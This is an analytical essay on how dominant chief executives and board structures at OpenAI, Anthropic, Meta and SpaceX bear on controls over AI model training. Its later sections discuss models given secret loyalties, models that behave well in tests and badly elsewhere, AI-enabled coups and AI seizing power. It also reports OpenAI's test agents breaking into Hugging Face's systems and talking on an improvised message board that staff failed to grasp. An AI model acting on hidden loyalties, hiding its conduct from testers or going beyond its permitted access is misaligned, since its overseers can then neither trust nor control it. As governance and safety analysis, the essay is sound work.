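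Anthropic has since revised the policy. The trust can now request an external review of the company's risk reports, according to *The Filing*, a thesythesis.ai blog post that is a rather weak source for the claim. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, which SpaceX's does not. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to unilaterally accept embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working within the company. In his reading, Anthropic would adopt the other measures in a proposal called Pacing the Frontier only if the whole industry did.

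None of this lets the trustees veto a model. Popular AI notes that they have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they can only advise the company and choose directors. Before the listing, Anthropic had to notify the trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. With enough notice, the trustees could ask their directors to intervene. If the founder-elected directors sided with management, stopping a release would take the same four votes as dismissing Amodei.

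## OpenAI: a chief executive removed and reinstated

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, a co-founder without controlling votes. They had the legal authority to do so, but four days later they agreed to take him back, and most of them lost their seats. Nobody has yet tried to dismiss the chief executive of SpaceX, Meta or Anthropic against his will.

### What the board could do

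OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to attract investors, but the nonprofit's board kept control. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* describes bylaws from 2016 that let a majority of directors add or remove board members, and shareholders had no power to replace directors.

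*Non-profit motives*, another article in The Economist, lists the six directors OpenAI had by November 2023. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were co-founders. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. A majority took four votes, so the three outsiders needed one of the founders, and Sutskever, the chief scientist, joined them.

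Altman had presented the board's power as a safeguard. In an interview that June, he said, "The board can fire me, I think that's important" (Guest and Meaker, 2023, *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*).

### Four days in November

Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel, waiting to watch a Formula 1 race, when Sutskever told him on a video call that he was fired, according to an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 about Karen Hao's book on the company (*因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？*, 2026). The board named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive (OpenAI, 2023). It said Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications" with the board (O'Brien, 2023), but gave no examples. In a note to staff that weekend, the company blamed a breakdown in communications and ruled out malfeasance and any problem with finances, safety or security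 (Fortune, 2023).

Brockman chaired the board but had not known about the meeting. The other directors removed him from the board too, and he quit. Murati then pushed to rehire both men, according to another article in Fortune (2023). The board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

Investors lobbied for Altman's return but had no votes to force it. Microsoft, the largest investor, also had little say over the board, but it could offer people jobs. Bloomberg Law notes that Microsoft hired Altman almost immediately. In an open letter, employees told the board to resign and said Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. Hundreds had signed by the Monday, and nearly all of the roughly 770 employees eventually did. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed.

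The directors gave in, and Altman returned as chief executive, at first without a seat on the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat. The old board could lawfully have kept Altman out, but OpenAI might then have lost nearly all its staff.

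### The directors' version and Altman's

Early reports contained speculation that the directors removed Altman because they thought he was selling AI products too fast. Sworn testimony from 2026 suggests that they were concerned about his honesty instead. The testimony comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, another co-founder, challenged OpenAI's turn towards profit and asked the court to remove Altman.

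Sutskever testified that he spent about a year collecting evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" for the directors, RTÉ reports. According to Newsday, Toner said the dismissal began when Sutskever confided in her and had no single cause. Robertson and Lopatto report that she also said she learned about the launch of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. In Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), Murati describes Altman telling one person one thing and another person the opposite. Hao's book traces a similar complaint to 2019, when some of Dario Amodei's colleagues at OpenAI thought Microsoft had received more access to the technology than Altman had told them.

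Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not tried to deceive the board. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* adds that he called himself honest and criticized how the directors handled his removal. In 2023, while negotiating his return, he had offered to apologize publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views in conversation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023). By making that offer he conceded part of the directors' case, although an apology was also little to give in exchange for getting his job back.

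The accounts against Altman agree with one another, but they are not independent, because the directors' beliefs rested partly on complaints that Sutskever and Murati had both brought to the board. The court never decided who was right. It dismissed Musk's claims because he had sued too late (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO, the latest in a stream of possible AI mega-sales*).

The new board had hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair. In March 2024 the firm found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) revisits this conclusion. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, which stated that the old directors had acted within their discretion but without a full inquiry, and that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. Altman regained his seat on the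 board.

Trust and safety are harder to separate than the summary suggests. The directors had to judge whether OpenAI was developing AI responsibly, and much of their information came from Altman. If they could not rely on it, they could not make that judgment, even if they had no complaint about any particular model.

The directors may also have lost because they were badly prepared. Some witnesses blamed poor legal advice, but experts interviewed for *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) said poor governance was the more likely cause. The board had a year's worth of Sutskever's evidence but showed none of it to the staff, and its first interim chief executive wanted Altman back. The directors might have won if they had offered a convincing explanation and had a successor willing to replace him.

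### Power without votes

Finkelstein's four sources of power do not make Altman look unusually strong.

| Source of power | Usual measure | Altman in November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Chairing the board | No, Brockman was chair |
| Ownership | Shares and founder status | No direct equity, but a co-founder |
| Expert | Years in the job | About four |
| Prestige | Standing outside the company | Former president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and famous since ChatGPT |

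Sam Altman's most valuable expertise was in raising money, and his years in the job are a poor measure of that skill. He began courting Microsoft in 2018. According to 中国企业家杂志, Bill Gates was unimpressed by an AI that played video games and a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube, because he wanted an assistant that could read and answer questions. OpenAI's researchers trained a larger language model partly to win him over, and OpenAI got $1 billion from Microsoft. A successor would inherit the contract without Altman's relationship with Microsoft.

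Altman also gained power from other people's shares, because employees owned part of the for-profit arm and stood to lose a lot of money if it collapsed. Sutskever's own vested shares were worth about $4 billion, according to documents released in the lawsuit. The signatures on the letter therefore do not measure how much the staff trusted Altman. Murati and Sutskever both signed it even though they had complained about him.

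Zhang argued that subordinates can restrain a chief executive when they are hard to replace. OpenAI's researchers were very hard to replace, but they used that leverage against the board. Microsoft's offer to hire them made their threat to leave credible, because they could move together and keep working for Altman. An index of CEO power would not measure the researchers' leverage or the effect of Microsoft's offer.

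### Who owns and controls OpenAI now

OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation like Anthropic. The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. At the time of the change, the Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. Later fundraising has reduced the Foundation's share to a little under a quarter.

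Altman still has no direct equity in OpenAI, so he has no shareholder votes and would bear none of a $1 million loss directly. He has invested in other companies, including some that want to do business with OpenAI. Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line* reports that he asked OpenAI to lead a funding round for Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he is one of the largest investors. If OpenAI paid too much for Helion shares, Altman could gain through his Helion stake without directly bearing any of OpenAI's loss, an incentive that the wedge does not measure.

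The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, set conditions for not objecting to the reorganization. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires the Foundation to give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or a significant cut in its own rights. Like the privacy order at Meta, these terms prevent the company from quietly removing its own checks.

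### If the directors wanted to dismiss Altman again

New bylaws have made it harder to dismiss Sam Altman through the company's board. They require the votes of two-thirds of its non-employee directors, whereas a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough. This comes from Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), a blog post about an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who was Musk's expert witness.

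OpenAI listed six non-employee directors on the company's board in mid-2026 and added two more in July. If none has left, dismissing Altman takes six of eight votes, so any three directors can block it.

The Foundation offers a way around them. Its board would have 11 members: Altman, the same eight, and two who do not vote on the company's board. The eight could split four to four over dismissing him.

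1. The four who want him out are two votes short on the company's board.
2. On the Foundation's board, the other two members join them, which makes six votes out of 11. If that board decides by simple majority, they control it.
3. The Foundation replaces two of Altman's supporters on the company's board.
4. The company's board now has six votes for dismissal, and he loses his job.

*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group of advocates critical of the change, says shareholders can also remove directors, but only by a two-thirds vote and no more than a third of the board in any year. If votes matched the ownership figures from October 2025, removing directors over the Foundation's objection would require support from Microsoft and the holders of about 84% of the remaining shares. The Foundation would then choose the replacements.

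Altman is therefore formally much easier to dismiss than Musk or Zuckerberg. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) nevertheless judged a second dismissal extremely unlikely, because he had much more influence over the new board. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* likewise says the Foundation's directors largely defer to him. D'Angelo is the only one left from 2023. But these are journalists' impressions, and directors who never oppose a chief executive in public may still do so in private.

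By April 2026 some shareholders were privately suggesting Taylor as Altman's successor, according to Mint, though Taylor praised Altman's leadership. A board that already had a replacement whom investors liked would be in a stronger position than the board that removed Altman, which went through two replacements in a weekend.

### Directors, auditors and financial controls

The Foundation chooses the company's directors, but nobody outside the Foundation elects the Foundation's directors. The two boards consist mostly of the same people, so the Foundation's directors are largely supervising themselves. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required at least two Foundation directors to be off the company's board within a year. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, was the first, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to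 work at OpenAI, became the second in September 2026. California's stricter wording calls for someone who was already a director in 2025, which Christiano was not.

California's terms also require a mostly independent company board and an audit and risk committee made up only of independent directors. The company's board decides who counts as independent. Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public confirmation by September of the audit committee's existence or membership. The group also pointed out that the two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

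Outsiders know less about financial controls at OpenAI than at any of the other three companies. OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC in June 2026, so it has not had to publish accounts or risk disclosures, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC*. Altman has since signalled that OpenAI will not list while safety risks are mounting, Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* reports. Without a listing, neither management nor an auditor has to report publicly on the controls, so the absence of a disclosed material weakness does not show whether they are sound. The 2023 dismissal is not evidence of bad accounts either, because both the company's note to staff and the law firm's review ruled out financial causes.

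### The last word on AI safety

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of managers called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice. Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, Stokel-Walker reports. But the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs, can demand more safeguards or halt a release, even if the model passes the framework's own thresholds. Anthropic's trustees have no such veto, and neither does anyone independent of the founder at SpaceX or Meta.

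Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He said that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is good evidence against the claim by Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because it has never imposed its values on the business (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). It does not show what would happen if Altman objected, because he apparently did not object in these cases.

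The committee's weak point is its access to information. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the same information as its directors. That helps only if the directors are well informed, and the 2023 board, which included Toner, was not. The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that they have their own staff. Meta's privacy committee, by contrast, has an outside assessor who must do independent testing.

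In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own agents were responsible. As early as May, staff had noticed agents communicating on an improvised message board but had not understood what it meant. Nobody has disclosed whether staff told the committee. OpenAI has assigned the committee to oversee the investigation.

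OpenAI's written rules do not reflect the committee's current powers. The Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, before the reorganization, describes the committee only as overseeing management's decisions. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how it complies with new laws. OpenAI (2026) states that the older framework remains the foundation, and in August the company promised to revise it. Critics call the new framework weaker, partly because it applies mainly to models released outside the company, but it is the one that can lead to penalties under California's SB 53.

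In September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and then held back one called GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns, according to *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Altman was publicly calling for a slowdown at the time, so the decision did not put him in conflict with anyone. But it suggests that the leverage that got him reinstated in 2023 could also be used against him. If the committee stopped a model he wanted to release, the outcome might depend on whether the researchers sided with him again.

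## What the evidence on financial controls implies for controls on AI training

The four chief executives depend on very different people to stay in office.

| | SpaceX | Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the votes | Elon Musk, 82% | Mark Zuckerberg, about 61% | Seven founders together, 50.1% on general matters | The nonprofit Foundation appoints all directors; Sam Altman has no shareholder votes |
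| Who can remove the chief executive | Only Musk himself | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | A board majority, which takes directors from both the trust's side and the founders' unless all four of the trust's directors agree | Two-thirds of non-employee directors, whom the Foundation can replace |
| Who appoints the overseers | Musk | Zuckerberg, with some protection for the privacy committee | The trust elects four of seven directors, one of them with the founders' consent | The Foundation's board, which mostly consists of the same people |
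| Who has the last word on safety | Nobody named; managers answer to Musk | The Chief AI Officer | Company leaders; the board and trust must approve some risk reports | Altman or his delegate, but a Foundation committee can halt a release |

The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk calls Elon Musk's protection from being fired from SpaceX uncommon even among controlling shareholders (quoted in Wang and Binnie, 2026, *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*).

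Some of the safety entries reflect recent changes. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect in June, bases the final decision on an overall judgement of the evidence but doesn't specify who makes that decision. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced its 2025 policy, requires the Chief AI Officer's approval before deployment. Anthropic's trustees have gained something close to a veto in one situation. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the trust must approve the risk report if the company justifies going ahead partly by the model's marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to dangers that exist anyway.

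### From false accounts to a misdirected model

If dominant leaders weaken the controls on a company's accounts, they may also weaken the controls on what the company trains its models to do and whom the models serve.

Suppose a developer promises that its chatbot will not favour the company's own interests. One engineer proposes new training examples, a second reviews them, and a separate team compares the trained model's answers with the promise. The chief executive could tell the first engineer to add 5,000 examples that play down criticism of the company, tell the reviewer that they correct for bias, and assign the testers to other subjects. The paperwork would be complete, as it was for the $50,000 payment to a consultancy that had done no work.

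In both finance and AI training, this kind of override depends on the leader appointing the checkers, or the people who appoint them. Meta's Chief AI Officer oversees the whole process of testing models and reducing their risks, and also supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk, who carries it out. The director's position is much like that of a finance chief who reports to the chief executive. Even an excellent director would have to defy their own boss to refuse an instruction.

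Staff who object depend on the same people. Meta is developing a procedure that lets employees report violations of its framework confidentially or anonymously, and promises to protect them from retaliation. The reports will go to its internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the director, so an employee who thinks the Chief AI Officer violated the framework would be reporting it partly to that officer.

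AI developers also report their own weaknesses. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to publish safety goals and grade its own progress towards them, but it does not treat them as hard commitments. xAI promises to document the results of its risk assessments. If companies that later restated their accounts had disclosed only about a third of their weak controls at the time, despite a legal duty and an outside audit, there is little reason to expect fuller disclosure from AI developers.

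Anthropic's policy recommends that once AI can do the work of a developer's whole research staff, or has greatly sped up AI progress, the developer should restrict the ability of insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get around its rules on using models. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone. Anthropic itself plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by employees. The AI would also look for training that departs from the constitution, the public document that sets out how Anthropic's models should behave.

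If it works, this would be a real control on training. How well it would constrain a chief executive depends on who receives the alerts and whether that person can act on them without the chief executive's permission. Insiders are hard to guard against even without such conflicts. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its main security standard had to cover, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026).

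### Different motives and very few cases

The accounting studies linked false accounts to the need for new capital, the value of stock options and the wish to meet analysts' forecasts. A chief executive who secretly redirects a model might instead want political influence or flattering answers about himself, and evidence about stock options does little to predict that. The studies apply better to a leader who skips safety tests to launch sooner, which resembles understaffing the accounts department to save money. They therefore give more reason to worry about neglected controls than about secret sabotage.

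There are also too few AI developers for the same kind of research. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a group that evaluates AI models, lists 12 companies with published policies. Suppose six of them have dominant leaders, and serious failures of training controls come to light at four of those six and at one of the others. The odds ratio would be 10, far larger than any in the accounting studies. But if dominant leaders made no difference, a gap at least that wide in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in eight.

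Current safety rankings show no clear pattern either. Founders have most of the votes at Anthropic, Meta and xAI, but in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic has the highest overall grade, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh with a failing grade. The index credits Anthropic partly for its transparency and its established safety framework, so a company may score well by describing its controls clearly, even if those controls would not restrain its leaders.

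The record is short and the standards keep changing. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had reached nine versions by July 2026, five of which it issued in 2026. A yearly count of violations would reflect changes in the rules as well as in conduct.

Misdirected training may also be harder to detect than false accounts. An auditor can ask a bank to confirm a balance, but nobody can reliably read a model's loyalties from the billions of numbers that make it up. Testers have to infer them from its behaviour, and a model could behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Underreporting is therefore a bigger problem than in accounting, and a lack of known cases is weak evidence that the controls work.

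### What financial reporting has that model training lacks

A developer adapting the definition of a material weakness to training would first need a public standard for how its model should behave, so that others could recognize departures from it. Meta has promised a document describing how each of its most advanced models should behave, followed by tests of how well the model complies. Anthropic's constitution could also serve as such a standard. Neither document defines which departures are material. If a model favoured its owner's products in one answer in 10,000, the defect might be trivial, but it might be serious if the model advised governments on what to buy.

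External review of training is narrower than the auditor's report on financial controls. According to GovAI, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy required a review only if a model was "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and the company had also removed a lot from the published risk report. Since April 2026, Anthropic's trust has been able to request a review in other cases and must approve the reviewers. This approval addresses one of the problems with audit committees, because the chief executive does not have the final choice of the expert.

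No general rule like the Sarbanes-Oxley certification requires an AI developer's chief executive to certify that the company trained a model as it said it did. Signing such a statement would make it harder for the executive to blame a subordinate later, and might encourage an honest executive to ask more questions first, though it would not stop a dishonest one. The quarterly certifications in Meta's privacy order show that a regulator can require certification of matters other than financial accounts.

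Model training also lacks a reliable equivalent of the restatement. A developer that finds a flaw can retrain the model and release a better version without saying that the earlier one was wrong. Meta has promised to update its published report on a model if new circumstances materially change its risk assessment, which is a little like a restatement. If every developer had to do this, researchers could compare the corrections with what each company had previously said about its controls, although they would still miss flaws that nobody found.

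### What the law requires of leaders

US federal policy has concentrated on removing obstacles to AI innovation, while states have kept passing their own laws, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The main state laws place duties on companies, so they affect a chief executive mostly by requiring the company to publish plans, report incidents or protect employees.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers risks from a developer's own use of its models as well as from their release, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A leader's private use of a model is therefore not automatically exempt. But a "catastrophic risk" under the law must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, so training a model to be secretly loyal to the chief executive would not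 count by itself. The law mainly helps subordinates. Covered employees can sue over retaliation, ask a court to stop it and recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, like California's law, requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It has no whistle-blower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and only the state can enforce it. It therefore gives less help than California's law to an engineer who refuses an improper instruction from the chief executive.

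Illinois's SB 315 comes closest to the model of financial controls. From 2028, it requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, and it sets rules for the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the independence rules cover financial ties. Developers must also run an anonymous reporting process and send summaries to officers and directors every quarter. This could give directors information that the chief executive has not filtered, although at SpaceX those directors would still owe their seats to Musk.

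The Illinois law also requires a developer to explain how it protects unreleased models against "unauthorized modification or transfer", according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). That could cover an engineer who secretly retrains a model. It less clearly covers a change ordered by the chief executive, because the company may have authorized it. An auditor could help only if the company's framework said who may approve such changes and required someone else to agree. A developer with a vague framework could pass the audit more easily than one with strict rules.

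All three state laws exclude lawful activity by the federal government from their definitions of catastrophic risk, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains. The laws are therefore of limited use if a developer's leader and a government misuse a model together under apparent legal authority.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". xAI's framework, which draws on the code of practice under the Act, includes harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole among these risks. This definition is broader than the American ones and could plausibly cover a leader's attempt to gain illegitimate power. But the four main dangers xAI lists are weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, none of which is specifically about the developer's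 own leaders.

The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company pays these fines, so its leaders bear the cost only in proportion to the shares they own.

In a law review article on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. Safety would then have its own board committee, as financial reporting does. The studies of audit committees suggest that a safety committee would do little under a dominant chief executive unless it had its own sources of information and he could not replace its members. KSL reports that when Anthropic filed to go public, its safety and risk committee consisted of Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis.

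### Leaders who might use AI to take power

In the most serious version of the concern, one person or a small group uses advanced AI to seize control of a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that this could happen. Their summary, *AI-enabled coups*, lists the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and includes established democracies among the countries at risk.

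Even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire and civil servants can refuse to carry out orders. If AI systems did their work and obeyed one leader, that leader would no longer need people to cooperate. The same applies inside a company. OpenAI's staff could force the board to reinstate Altman in 2023 because the company could not run without them, and staff might one day use the same leverage to stop a chief executive. They would lose that leverage if AI could replace them, and Anthropic recommends controls on the chief executive at that point.

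A leader could also give a model a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve its users or a government while working for him. If that model helped train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. Finally, a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for weapons development, strategy, persuasion or hacking.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to enforce rules against misuse, check their models for secret loyalties and give several parties access to their best systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. Most of these measures apply segregation of duties on a larger scale, since a plot would need the cooperation of more people or systems that the leader does not control.

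The argument holds only if AI surpasses top human experts in the skills needed to seize power, and if rivals, courts and armed forces fail to respond in time. Competition between developers would make exclusive access harder to keep, but it would offer less protection against a hidden loyalty in a model that a government already used. Sharing the most powerful systems would also mean that more people could misuse or steal them.

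Readers on the forum LessWrong debated how such a coup would affect the separate danger of AI seizing power for itself. One argument in the comments on *AI-enabled coups* is that if AI seized a country and handed it to the person giving the orders, that would at least be evidence that developers could make AI obey. A commenter replied that a plotter would have to trust the AI with the seizure and could not easily have humans supervise it at the same time, which would make it much easier for a disobedient system to take power. The reply is persuasive, and if it is right, controls that make it hard for one person to redirect a model would reduce both dangers.

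The accounting research supports only one step in this argument, that subordinates and boards often fail to stop a dominant leader. It provides no evidence about how many leaders would want to seize power or whether AI could make that possible.

### When founders protect safety from investors

Founder control could also make models safer. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that shareholders elect and remove directors, that only shareholders can sue them for failing in their duties, and that companies often pay directors in shares. Directors who delay a profitable model for safety reasons may therefore be risking their seats and their own money. A founder with a secure majority can delay the model and ignore shareholders' complaints.

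Investors do care about this. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, investors and clients of Anthropic spent the weekend of OpenAI's 2023 crisis asking Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not.

Musk has made a related argument about Tesla, where he wanted more votes before building up its AI because he feared that activist investors would take over. But Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* reports that he also told investors on a 2025 call that he should have "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy". SpaceX's charter gives him enough control to prevent his removal.

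Some investors push for more safety, however. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, The Straits Times reports. Shareholder activists had tried for years to raise the issue at its annual meetings, but the company resisted. In that case, the founder's votes protected management from shareholders asking for more caution.

A company can shield safety from investors without giving one founder control, by appointing outside guardians of its mission. There is little experience of how well this works. Only three companies have given such guardians the power to override investors, according to a Fortune article about a Harvard paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. The arrangement ended badly at Ben & Jerry's, which accused its parent, Unilever, of dismissing its chief executive over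 his support for political activism.

The best evidence would come from decisions on which founders, investors and safety staff disagreed. It would support protecting founders if they often delayed models that investors wanted to release, and restraining them if they often released models that their own safety staff wanted to hold back. A founder could do both. To provide this evidence, developers would have to record each request for a delay, who made it, what it would cost and who decided, and let an outsider check the record. The two delays that OpenAI's safety committee formally requested don't help, because nobody seems to have objected to them.

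Auditors could also measure how much they miss. Suppose a trusted outside group plants 20 hidden loyalties in test models, and an auditor who does not know where they are finds 12. That gives a detection rate of 60%, a figure that accounting studies have had to assume. If the auditor then uses the same methods on a company's real models and finds three hidden loyalties, the true number is probably nearer five. However, a leader might hide a loyalty better than the testers did, and the real detection rate would then be lower.
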